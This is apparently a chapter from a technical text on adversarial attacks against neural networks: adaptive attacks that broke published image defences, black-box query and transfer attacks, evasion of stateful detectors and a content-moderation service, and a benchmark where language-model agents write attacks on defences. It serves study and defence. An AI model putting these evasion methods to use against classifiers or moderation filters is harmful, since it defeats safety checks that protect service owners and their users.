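Averaging several gradients cancels noise, as the last section showed, but it also matters when each gradient is exact. Suppose a defence mirrors the image half the time, which swaps two of its pixels. If the attacker changes those pixels by u and v, each at most 0.3, the margin is 0.2 − 3u + 2v without mirroring and 0.2 − 3v + 2u with it.

An attacker who considers only the unmirrored image raises pixel u and lowers pixel v. The margin becomes −1.3 if the defence leaves the image alone but 1.7 if it mirrors it, so the attack fails half the time. The average of the two gradients is −0.5 for each pixel, so an attacker who uses the average raises both. The margin is then −0.1 whether or not the defence mirrors the image, so the attack always succeeds.

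Athalye and colleagues use this method under the name expectation over transformation, or EOT. It rests on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Here t is the defence's random transformation and t₁ to tₙ are fresh samples of it at every step.

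One defence for ImageNet photographs enlarged each 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, giving 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. Its designers attacked a small fixed set of these, which reduced accuracy to 32.8 percent, and wrote that an attack over many more would be computationally impossible. But an attacker only needs to estimate the average over all the combinations, and a sample is enough for that. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0 percent, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network ten times out of ten.

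An attack that averaged ten gradients at each step broke stochastic activation pruning, a defence that switches off units at random. Its designers had tested it against an attack that took a single gradient step. Averaging gradients also worked against defences that were both random and non-differentiable, such as one that rebuilt photographs from patches of clean images, when combined with a differentiable approximation of the defence.

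### Nine defences from 2018

The next table gives the accuracy of each of the nine defences after Athalye and colleagues attacked it. The budget on CIFAR-10 is about 8/255, except for cascade adversarial training, where it is half that.

| Defence | Images | How the attack worked | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Stand-in | 0 |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Stand-in and averaging | 0 |
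| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Averaging | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Averaging | 0 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | High-confidence inputs | 5 |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Stand-in | 9 |
| Defense-GAN | Handwritten digits | Stand-in | 55 |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Ordinary gradients | 47 |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Ordinary gradients | 15 |

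The first seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one an image generator can produce. Some of the generator's own images are adversarial, and a perfect version of the defence would leave them unchanged. The real version searches imperfectly for the closest image and so alters them, which is why the attack succeeded only 45 percent of the time.

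Local intrinsic dimensionality detects adversarial inputs by their distance from neighbouring inputs. It missed adversarial inputs that the network misclassified with high confidence, even when the attacker had ignored the detector. Its inventors had tried to evade it and failed, although they had not proposed it as a defence.

### Thirteen more, and an objective for each

Designers responded by running adaptive attacks themselves. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no new defences were tested this way in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. Using only well-known techniques, they attacked thirteen recent defences from the leading machine-learning conferences and broke every one, in most cases reducing its accuracy under attack to that of an undefended network. Many designers had mistakenly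 reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to change it for the new one.

*The Odds are Odd* introduced a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how the classifier's scores shift. In an ordinary photograph of a dog, "dog" leads by a moderate amount and keeps its lead when noise is added. PGD pushes the wrong class as far ahead as it can, so the lead is abnormally large. Carlini and Wagner's attack stops just past the decision boundary, where a little noise often reverses the answer. Either pattern can reveal the attack, so attacks had to change to evade the detector. The paper reported that the detector caught 71.4 percent of adversarial inputs at 8/255.

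They had even tried PGD with gradients averaged over the noise. This made the wrong answer stable but left its lead too large, because the attack was still maximising the wrong thing. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a natural image x* from another class and searched for a change that gave the attacked image the same scores:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|z(x+\delta)-z(x^*)\big\|_2^2$$

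If the attacked cat image has the scores of a real dog image, the network answers "dog" and that answer's lead over the others looks normal, so one objective targets both the classifier and the detector. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17 percent of the results. A more elaborate version of the detector, with ten sources of noise, caught 10 percent. After Tramèr and colleagues averaged the objective over the noise, the detector caught none of the attacked images, though it flags some natural images by mistake.

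Another defence, k-winners-take-all, is designed to make the gradient useless to an attacker. It keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input can change which values are kept and make the output jump. Its designers reported 50.0 percent accuracy at 8/255 for a version with adversarial training. The loss is roughly flat between jumps, and the gradient at a point doesn't show how the loss changes beyond the next jump. Tramèr and colleagues therefore estimated the slope over the whole neighbourhood, using 20,000 random points at each of 100 steps, and reduced accuracy to 0.16 percent.

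That attack may use two million evaluations per image, about 200 times as many as AutoAttack, the standard bundle of attacks. Athalye and colleagues argue that such extra computation does not make a network more robust, even if finding an adversarial input takes ten seconds instead of one. They are right about robustness, but the defence did make the search harder, since it needed more computation.

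Other breaks took very little computation. One defence applied the function log(exp(y)) to its output, which mathematically equals y but makes the gradients numerically unstable, and deleting that function broke the defence. Another defence combined three networks, four scoring terms and repeated random sampling. On handwritten digits, it misclassified an unaltered image 5 to 10 percent of the time by chance, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the answer was wrong. Its designers could have fixed this by taking more samples, but the defence would have taken longer to answer.

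These attacks required someone to read the defence closely. Tramèr and colleagues worked from the paper and the source code, guessed why the original tests might have failed, tried an objective, looked at what went wrong and tried again. They kept their attacks as close as possible to plain gradient descent because it is easier to see why a simple attack has failed. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

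*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that simple search algorithms such as PGD broke image defences far more effectively than any human could, and that the best adaptive attack on most defences was for a person to write some code and run it. The labour lies in deciding what the code should maximise and getting it to work with the defence.

### Giving the work to AI agents

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models could do that work. Their agents are models that can read and write files, run code and use the results to decide what to do next. Each agent receives a defence's source code, a working forward pass, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images. It can also receive the paper describing the defence, although this didn't help in early experiments.

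To collect the defences, they filtered almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years. This left 211 papers with public code and sufficiently different methods. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of manual effort, usually because it depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. They ended up with 51 implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, they added 24 defences from a Google self-study course. These are published methods rewritten to be as easy to analyse as possible.

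An attack counts as a success if it brings a network's accuracy below half of its accuracy on unaltered images. This rule is lenient in that an attack can succeed while leaving many adversarial inputs unfound, but it may also make a score of 100 percent impossible. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, would have to fall below 43.7 percent accuracy, and AutoAttack left a network of this kind at 44.04 percent.

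In the final version of July 2025, Carlini and colleagues report the following success rates:

| Agent | Teaching versions (%) | Real code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87 | 37 |

Claude is a family of language models from Anthropic, and Opus 4 is the newer of the two in the table. The models performed almost equally well on the teaching versions, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real defences. The exact ratio is uncertain because the March 2025 preprint gives two different counts for Sonnet 3.5 on the real code, 6 and 9 out of 51.

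These results weaken the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. An agent can write a new program for each defence, which gets around the problem that no fixed program could break them all. Some of the successes may be partly due to attacks in the models' training data, since other researchers had already published attacks on some of the defences. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because giving an agent the published attack did not noticeably raise its success rate.

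In March 2025, an attempt to break one defence cost only $0.51 with Sonnet 3.5 and $3.74 with OpenAI's o1. Trying all 51 real defences with Sonnet 3.5 cost about $26, or roughly three to four dollars for each one it broke. A run took 24 to 56 hours on a machine with one graphics processor, apparently for the whole set of 75.

No results for newer models seem to have been published. The benchmark's public log of attacks, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model later than Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025. Given how much Opus 4 improved on Sonnet 3.5, an agent from late 2026 could probably do much better than the 37 percent of July 2025.

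### Why real code was harder

In the March 2025 preprint, Carlini and colleagues split the work into four steps, based on how a person would attack a defence, and describe where the agents got stuck. The agent first turns the defence into a function that takes an image and returns class probabilities. It then makes this function differentiable, tries a single gradient step to check that the direction is useful, and extends the attack to many steps. The table shows how many of the 51 real defences the agents got through each step with. GPT-4o and o3-mini are also OpenAI models.

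| Agent | Forward pass | Usable gradient | One-step attack | Many-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 31 | 22 | 13 | 11 |
| Sonnet 3.5 | 15 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| o1 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 14 | 12 | 5 | 3 |

Sonnet 3.7 failed on 40 defences, 20 of them before it had computed any gradient. Most often, the defence altered the image with ordinary Python code that the agent could not convert into operations on arrays of numbers. With some randomised defences, the agent had a correct version but discarded it because its outputs did not exactly match the original's.

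The agents could not compute a gradient for another nine defences, almost always because the defence had a non-differentiable part with no obvious stand-in. For nine more, they computed a gradient, but following it did not lead to adversarial inputs, and they never found the right repair. In one case the agent had replaced a non-differentiable step with a function that returned the sum of the input pixels, which made a gradient computable but had nothing to do with the original step. Deciding where one step ends and the next begins takes some judgement, as Carlini and colleagues admit, but counting the final successes does not.

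Old software was a large part of the problem. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a neural network library that has since changed a great deal. The agents kept calling functions that do not exist in that version. Sonnet 3.7 broke 11 of the other 35 defences. The teaching versions remove nearly all these obstacles and keep the mathematical idea of each defence, so the gap in results between the two sets mostly reflects the difficulty of working with research code. A person would face the same obstacles, which protect a network only until someone gets the code to run.

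Sonnet 3.7 broke 13 of the 24 teaching versions, while Sonnet 3.5 broke 18, but Sonnet 3.7 did better on the real ones. Working with messy code is evidently a different skill from finding an attack.

### Defences that survive

Not every defence breaks. Athalye and colleagues tried to lower the figures for two of the nine defences they examined and could not. Both were forms of adversarial training, and the designers of the better one had already run all five checks for masked gradients. Tramèr and colleagues say that the original tests had not shown the thirteen defences they examined to work, but they do not say that the ideas behind them are worthless.

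*RobustBench*, the public leaderboard, restricts the defences it accepts. Its maintainers call adaptive evaluations very time-consuming and think they are mostly unnecessary under these restrictions. Entries must generally have non-zero gradients, make no random choices and contain no optimisation loop. These conditions would exclude at least six of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients in 2018. For the remaining networks, AutoAttack gives a reasonable estimate of robust accuracy with no labour beyond running it. The maintainers also accept results from adaptive attacks that find a lower accuracy.

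Robust accuracy on the *RobustBench* leaderboard has risen steadily but slowly. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best network published in 2019 has a robust accuracy of 59.53 percent. The best from 2020 has 65.87 percent, from 2023 71.07 percent and from 2024 73.71 percent. The 2024 network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). When Bunzel reviewed the leaderboard in July 2026, the average over all 98 networks was 53.44 percent, and none was from after 2024.

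Sources disagree about which network ranks first. Bunzel's figure of 75.28 percent for the leader comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which describes adding an operation to adversarially trained networks to suppress small variations of each internal feature around its average. *MeanSparse* reports that this raised the record under AutoAttack from 73.71 to 75.28 percent. But *RobustBench*'s own table lists the same network in second place at 73.10 percent, slightly below the network without the operation. It lists a second network with the operation at 68.94 percent, compared with 71.07 percent for one of the same design without it.

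The dispute is over less than two percentage points. A stronger attack on the modified networks would explain both figures, because the leaderboard records the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated. An operation that flattens small variations has little or no slope where it flattens them, much like rounding, so a stand-in gradient might help an attacker there. If a stronger attack is the explanation, the added operation made the search harder without making the networks more robust, and the best public figure is 73.71 percent.

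Making a network robust lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. The leading defended networks classify about 93.6 percent of these images correctly, while the best undefended network reaches 99.5 percent. Part of this gap comes from comparing different designs. Bunzel compared each defended network with an undefended one of the same or a similar design and found an average drop in accuracy of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

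## Searching without access to the network's inside

Most of the attacks on defended networks used the defence's code and weights. Someone who uses a commercial image service has neither, so they cannot run backpropagation through its network. They can still attack a substitute network and try the resulting images on the service, or submit altered images to the service and use its answers to guide the search. The number of queries a search needs depends heavily on whether the service returns a score for every class or only a label.

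### Attacking a substitute

An adversarial input found on one network often fools another, an effect researchers call transfer. The attacker trains or downloads a network for the same task, attacks it with PGD or another white-box method, and submits the resulting image to the target, so the search takes no queries to the target. Zou and colleagues used transfer to get around the misleading gradients of classifiers trained by reinforcement learning.

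Serban and colleagues take transfer as a sign that different learning algorithms arrive at similar decision boundaries. Transfer can work even when the two networks match only loosely. If both were linear, a step along the substitute's gradient would lower the target's margin by c times as much as an equal step along the target's own gradient, where c is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. In an image of 3,072 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the target's gradient, so a cosine of 0.2 is ten times as large. If the target's own gradient leads to an adversarial input at an ℓ2 distance of 0.3, a substitute's gradient with a cosine of 0.2 leads to one at 1.5, which is still shorter than a change of 8/255 to every value.

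*Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues, 2017) measured transfer on CIFAR-10 by computing all the adversarial inputs on a wide ResNet with ordinary training, then trying them on other networks. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded with perturbations of size 8/255, with random noise of the same size for comparison.

| Target | Noise | Untargeted, one step | Untargeted, many steps | Targeted, one step | Targeted, many steps |
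|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 19.4 | 74.5 | 99.0 | 15.8 | 71.8 |
| Plain convolutional network | 22.2 | 37.4 | 33.7 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| ResNet-32 with adversarial training | 21.4 | 23.2 | 22.3 | – | – |

The untargeted rates appear to include pictures that the target misclassifies without any attack. The plain network misclassifies about 19 percent of unaltered pictures, so transfer added at most 19 percentage points. On the adversarially trained network, which misclassifies about 21 percent, transfer added almost nothing. Extra steps helped greatly between the two ResNets but not against the plain network, probably because they tailor the pictures to details of the substitute that only a similar network shares.

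Targeted errors transfer less well because one particular class has to overtake all the others. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier attack on Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, that used a group of ImageNet networks as the substitute. Only 18 percent of the targeted inputs transferred.

An attacker who cannot download a suitable substitute has to train one, which *Superpixel Attack* (2025) notes takes a lot of computation. Sharing a substitute spreads that computation over many images. In *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026), a group of users pool their queries to a platform, build a proxy of its classifier, and use it to work out how to alter their own images. With 500 queries allowed per user, a group of 37 did better than users who each ran Square Attack alone. The test favoured the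 proxy because the proxy had the same architecture as the platform's classifier, and the version of Square Attack used may not have been the most efficient for targeted errors.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the service returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient and use it to run PGD. Bhagoji and colleagues began with finite differences, raising and lowering each input value in turn. This takes 6,144 queries per gradient for a CIFAR-10 image, or 61,440 for a ten-step attack. The attack succeeded on every image they tried.

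They then divided the values into random groups of eight, changed the values in each group together and used the group's average slope for all eight. This reduced the ten-step attack to about 8,000 queries, and it still succeeded on 99 percent of images against the ResNet-32. The single-step attack's success rate fell more, from 86.0 to 66.8 percent. If the derivatives within a group are unrelated, the grouped estimate has a cosine similarity of about 1/√8, or 0.35, with the true gradient. In a longer attack, the errors partly cancel because the groups change at each step.

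Bhagoji and colleagues also tried the method on Clarifai's content-moderation system, with a larger perturbation limit of 32/255. After 192 queries, the system rated a photograph of drugs as "safe" with a confidence of 0.96.

Ilyas and colleagues used natural evolution strategies, a method that probes random patterns covering the whole image:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2q\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\big[F(x+\sigma u_i)-F(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

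Here F is the score the attacker wants to raise, u₁ to u_q are random patterns and σ is a small number. Each pair of queries measures the slope along one pattern, and the sum gives more weight to patterns with a steeper slope. The attack was tested on Inception v3, whose input has 268,203 numbers. It could change each number by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 13/255), and the target class for each image was chosen at random. It succeeded on 99.2 percent of images with a median of 11,550 queries.

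### How dimension and smoothness set the number of probes

A random direction in d dimensions typically has a cosine of 1/√d with the gradient. Combining q random probes raises this to about √(q/d), as long as q is much smaller than d. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per step, in 25 pairs, which gives a cosine of only about 0.01 for Inception v3. The median attack therefore made progress over about 231 steps, even though each step was very inaccurate.

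The earlier bounds on slope and curvature show what this inaccuracy costs. For a gradient of length g and a curvature bound β, a well-chosen step along the true gradient lowers the margin by at least g²/(2β). If the step has a cosine of c with the gradient, the guaranteed fall is c² times as large. With c² equal to q/d, closing a margin of m takes up to (d/q) × 2βm/g² steps of q probes each, so the total is about

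$$d\times\frac{2\beta m}{g^2}$$

This is d times the number of steps in the white-box estimate, however the attacker divides the probes among steps. With m = 1, g = 1 and β = 2, the white-box estimate was 4 steps, while an attacker who sees only the network's scores needs about 12,000 probes for a CIFAR-10 picture and over a million for an Inception v3 photograph. Doubling the curvature doubles both the steps and the probes.

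Real attacks need far fewer probes than this because image networks do not treat every pixel independently. If neighbouring pixels have similar effects, the attacker can change them together and search over far fewer dimensions. *AutoZOOM* (2018) reduces the number of dimensions with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images, and also averages random probes.

An attacker who takes sign steps can also ignore the sizes of the derivatives. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) considers an idealised case in which each query reveals how many signs in a guess are wrong, information that scores reveal only indirectly. Recovering all n signs then takes on the order of n/log₂(n+1) queries, or about 265 for an input of 3,072 numbers.

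### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), the gradient-free member of AutoAttack, changes one randomly placed square of the image at a time. It first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifting every colour channel up or down by the full budget. At each later step, it randomly moves the whole square to the upper or lower limit in each colour channel, and keeps the change only if the margin falls. The squares start at 5 percent of the image's area and shrink as the search goes on.

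This random search succeeds where random noise fails because it keeps every improvement. Suppose an image has 100 blocks that affect the margin independently, and each has to become either lighter or darker. A random guess gets all 100 right about once in 10^30 attempts, but testing the blocks one at a time takes 100 trials.

Squares suit convolutional networks because each filter processes a small patch of the image. A 6 by 6 square contains 16 complete 3 by 3 patches, while a 3 by 12 rectangle of the same area contains 10. On a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, changing scattered pixels with independent signs took an average of 401 queries. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced this to 153, and giving each colour channel in a square a single sign reduced it to 73.

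The next table shows results for untargeted attacks on ImageNet networks, all with a budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. The query counts cover only successful attacks. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) introduces RIBA, a newer method, and includes a new run of Square Attack.

| Network | Attack | Tested by | Success (%) | Average queries | Median queries |
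|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Square Attack | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 100.0 | 31 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | Square Attack | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 100.0 | 73 | 11 |
| Inception v3 | Square Attack | Andriushchenko and colleagues | 99.7 | 197 | 24 |
| Inception v3 | Square Attack | Krone and colleagues | 99.6 | 221 | 31 |
| Inception v3 | RIBA | Krone and colleagues | 99.2 | 239 | 66 |
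| ViT-B/16 | Square Attack | Krone and colleagues | 99.9 | 204 | 102 |
| ViT-B/16 | RIBA | Krone and colleagues | 100.0 | 311 | 79 |

A median of 1 on VGG-16 means the initial stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. The stripes work less well on ViT-B/16, a transformer, perhaps because Andriushchenko and colleagues chose them for convolutional networks.

RIBA trains a tiny network with six hidden units to predict, from the queries so far, how well a change to the image will work. It then uses this network to update its next guess 120 times before each query. The tiny network is in effect a substitute for the target around a single image, so the attacker needs fewer queries but does more computation on their own machine. For ImageNet, Krone and colleagues also search at a lower resolution and enlarge the result. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at 8/255, RIBA needed a median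 of 50 queries, compared with 67 for Square Attack.

A few difficult images account for many of an attack's queries. On Inception v3, Square Attack averaged 2,779 queries on the hardest 5 percent of images. If these were the images hardest for Square Attack itself, they accounted for more than 60 percent of all its queries. RIBA had a higher median but averaged fewer queries, 2,069, on the hardest 5 percent.

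Adversarial training lowers the success rate of attacks and raises the number of queries that a successful attack needs. Krone and colleagues attacked a leading CIFAR-10 network, adversarially trained at 8/255, using 100 pictures that it classified correctly. RIBA succeeded on 18 percent of them, with a median of 414 queries. On the ordinary ResNet-18, it succeeded on every picture, with a median of 50. PGD with 10,000 steps and full access to the weights also succeeded on 18 percent against the adversarially trained network. Access to the weights therefore gave no large advantage, though a sample of 100 is too small to reveal a difference of a few points.

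Searching with scores alone can find more adversarial inputs than searching with gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which was trained to resist ℓ∞ changes. They instead allowed ℓ2 changes of up to 2.5. PGD, which uses gradients, reduced the classifier's accuracy to 69.2 percent in one run and 36.0 percent with 100 restarts. Square Attack, which uses only scores, reduced it to 2.4 percent in one run. PGD did worse because the network masks its gradients under the ℓ2 norm.

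### Following the boundary with labels alone

If the service returns only a label, a small change to the original image usually produces the same answer, so the attacker learns nothing from it. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore started from an image that the network already misclassifies, however different it looks, and moved it towards the original. Their Boundary Attack takes random steps and keeps those that bring the image closer while the answer stays wrong. *SurFree* (2021) traces the attack's main ideas to work from 1997 onwards on removing watermarks from protected images.

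Boundary Attack learns little from the steps it rejects. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used every answer to estimate a gradient. Their method first runs a binary search between the original and the misclassified image to find a point on the decision boundary, where small changes do affect the label. It then probes B random directions u_b around that point and computes

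$$\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

where φ is +1 if the answer is wrong and −1 if it is right. The program steps in the resulting direction, further into the region of wrong answers, and runs another binary search towards the original.

In the two-input network from the section on backpropagation, these one-bit answers are enough to find nearly the best direction. The network's margin near the original input is 3x₁ − 4x₂, so the point (0.56, 0.42) is on the boundary. From that point, lowering x₁ or raising x₂ gives a wrong answer, and the opposite changes give a right one. The sum therefore points along (−1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.99 with the best direction, (−3, 4).

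The estimate gets much less accurate as the number of dimensions grows. For an image of 3,072 numbers and a nearly flat boundary, an estimate from 100 one-bit answers has a cosine of about 0.14 with the true gradient, compared with about 0.18 for an estimate from 100 measured slopes. A label is therefore almost as useful as a score at the boundary, but an attacker who sees only labels needs extra queries to reach the boundary and to return to it after each step.

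Curvature limits how far the probes can reach. Chen and colleagues proved that the average estimate has a cosine with the true gradient of at least

$$1-\frac{9\beta^2\delta^2d^2}{8g^2}$$

where δ is the length of a probe. With 3,072 numbers and β equal to g, guaranteeing a cosine of 0.9 requires probes no longer than about 0.0001. Such a probe changes each value by far less than one step out of 255, so a service that accepts only ordinary image files would round it away. Larger probes may still work, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

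Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on ResNets. The table gives the median size of the smallest ℓ∞ change found, in steps out of 255, after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries.

| Images and goal | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJumpAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 32, 27, 5 | 6, 2, 1 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 97, 74, 10 | 34, 7, 3 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 67, 60, 8 | 15, 4, 2 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 157, 152, 83 | 84, 56, 23 |

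For untargeted attacks on ImageNet that use only the network's labels, the median change falls below 0.05, or about 13 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale, at some point between 1,000 and 5,000 queries. Square Attack, which uses the network's scores, needs a median of 11 queries to succeed within the 0.05 limit on a similar ResNet. For targeted attacks that use only labels, the median change was still above 0.05 after 20,000 queries.

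Ilyas and colleagues measured the value of scores more directly by giving one targeted method less and less information. When the classifier returned only the top class and its score, success fell from 99.2 to 93.6 percent and the median number of queries rose from 11,550 to 49,624. With only the top label, success was 90 percent and the median was 2.7 million queries, about 54 times as many. Nearly all of that last increase came from replacing the missing score by testing 50 slightly noisy copies of each image and counting how often the target label appeared.

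### Printed images

Some systems receive their input through a camera, so the attacker cannot set each pixel exactly. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) computed adversarial inputs for Inception v3, printed them on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and classified the cropped photographs. They did not try to adapt the inputs to the camera. The table gives results in percent for a budget of 16/255, with about 100 images per attack.

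| Attack | Accuracy on files | Accuracy on photographs | Successes lost in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3 | 36.4 | 12.5 |
| Many steps, away from the correct class | 28.4 | 49.0 | 40.4 |
| Many steps, towards the least likely class | 1.0 | 60.0 | 72.2 |

The network classified 71 to 80 percent of the photographs of unaltered images correctly, so every attack still lowered its accuracy. But the attack that was most effective on image files was the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps produce subtler patterns, which printing and photography destroy more easily. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80 or 90 percent of the successful many-step attacks in tests on files, while changes in brightness and contrast undid few.

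When Kurakin and colleagues printed only images that the network misclassified with at least 80 percent confidence, only the one-step attack became more effective. Accuracy on photographs of the prints fell to 5.1 percent for that attack but rose to 87.5 percent for the attack towards the least likely class.

These results are a lower limit on what an attacker can do. Someone with a substitute network could simulate many lighting conditions and camera angles and average the gradients over them, as Athalye and colleagues did against defences that use randomness. An attacker who could reach the target only through its camera would need a new printout or display for every query, which makes transfer more attractive. Kurakin and colleagues showed that transfer is possible in this setting when their printed images also fooled a phone app that ran a different network.

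### Charges, rate limits and detection

The owner of a service can make queries expensive or slow. In 2018, Clarifai charged $2.40 or more per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, according to Ilyas and colleagues. At that price, their median targeted attack would have cost about $22 if the service returned scores and $6,500 if it returned only labels, while a typical untargeted Square Attack would have been free. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, according to Chen and colleagues. At that rate, the 2.7 million queries of the label-only attack would have taken 25 hours, and the 11,550 queries of the score-based attack would have taken less than seven minutes. Charges and rate limits therefore do little to stop an untargeted attack when the service returns scores.

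A more direct obstacle is detection, because query attacks submit many nearly identical images. A service can store a compact record of recent queries and flag a series that looks too similar. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes such a detector, which identified attacks within an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Krone and colleagues found that Square Attack needed a median of 67 queries on CIFAR-10 and 31 on Inception v3, so a typical attack on CIFAR-10 would trigger the alarm before it succeeded, while many attacks on ImageNet might finish first. This comparison is only approximate because the tests used different networks.

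Detectors can also flag innocent users, such as someone who uploads several photographs of the same object. The same work found that Blacklight, an earlier detector, could not distinguish these harmless uploads from attacks. A detector that looks for similar queries also cannot catch an attacker who does the whole search on a substitute network and submits a single image.

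## Searching over text, where inputs cannot be changed by small amounts

An attacker working on an image can change every pixel slightly, recompute the gradient and repeat. Text can't be changed this gradually because a language model reads it as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. The smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes a whole token, so an attacker can't move a tenth of the way from "good" to "terrific".

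The network's first layer converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers stored in a table, and backpropagation gives a gradient for these numbers just as it does for pixel values. But the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to an embedding, and almost no point near a token's embedding corresponds to a token. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) raises this objection to an early attack that made small changes to embeddings without changing the sentence itself.

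Training a network against changes to embeddings that no real text could produce protects it less than training against changes to the text itself. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a network that reads news articles one character at a time and sorts them by topic. Their attack succeeded on 98.16 percent of articles before either kind of training, 87.43 percent after training on perturbed embeddings, and 69.32 percent after training on articles with swapped characters.

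The perturbation budget for text is usually a number of edits, plus rules that preserve the meaning. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) point out in *Searching for a Search Method* that if each of W words has T permitted substitutes, there are (T+1)^W − 1 altered texts. A 20-word sentence with 10 substitutes per word has about 7 × 10^20, which is far too many to try but far fewer than the 10^3780 permitted variants of the cat picture. Text is hard to search more because the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of replacing a whole word than because there are so many candidates.

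### Estimating the effect of a swap

Ebrahimi and colleagues used the gradient anyway, as an estimate. If token a has embedding e_a and a possible replacement b has embedding e_b, the swap changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta L\;\approx\;(e_b-e_a)\cdot\nabla_{e_a}L$$

One forward and one backward pass give the gradient, and a dot product then scores every token in the vocabulary as a replacement at every position. For a text of 30 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,500, testing each replacement directly would take 975,000 forward passes.

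The same estimate has harmless uses. *ADAPT* (2026) describes it as part of a search for prompts that reveal what a feature inside a language model responds to. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it to choose edits that make a model's written reasoning less useful for training a copy.

The estimate can fail badly, as a small sentiment classifier shows. Suppose it correctly labels "The film was enjoyable" as positive, and that its margin depends on the last word's embedding (u, v) as follows:

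$$m(u,v)=0.2+2\max(0,u)-3\max(0,v-1)$$

"Enjoyable" has the embedding (0.4, 0.5), so the margin is 1. The second unit is off at that point, and the gradient is (2, 0). The attacker may replace the word with any of three others that a reader would still take as positive:

| Word | Embedding | Estimated change | True change | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pleasant | (−0.6, 0.5) | −2.0 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
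| fine | (0.1, 0.7) | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| watchable | (0.3, 1.5) | −0.2 | −1.7 | −0.7 |

The estimate ranks "pleasant" first and "watchable" last, but "watchable" is the only word that fools the classifier. On the way to "pleasant", the first unit switches off after two fifths of the distance, and the margin stops falling. On the way to "watchable", the second unit switches on halfway, which the gradient at the starting point does not reflect. The jump to "fine" is about a third as long as the others, and it is the only one along which the function stays linear and the estimate is exact.

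### How far off the estimate is

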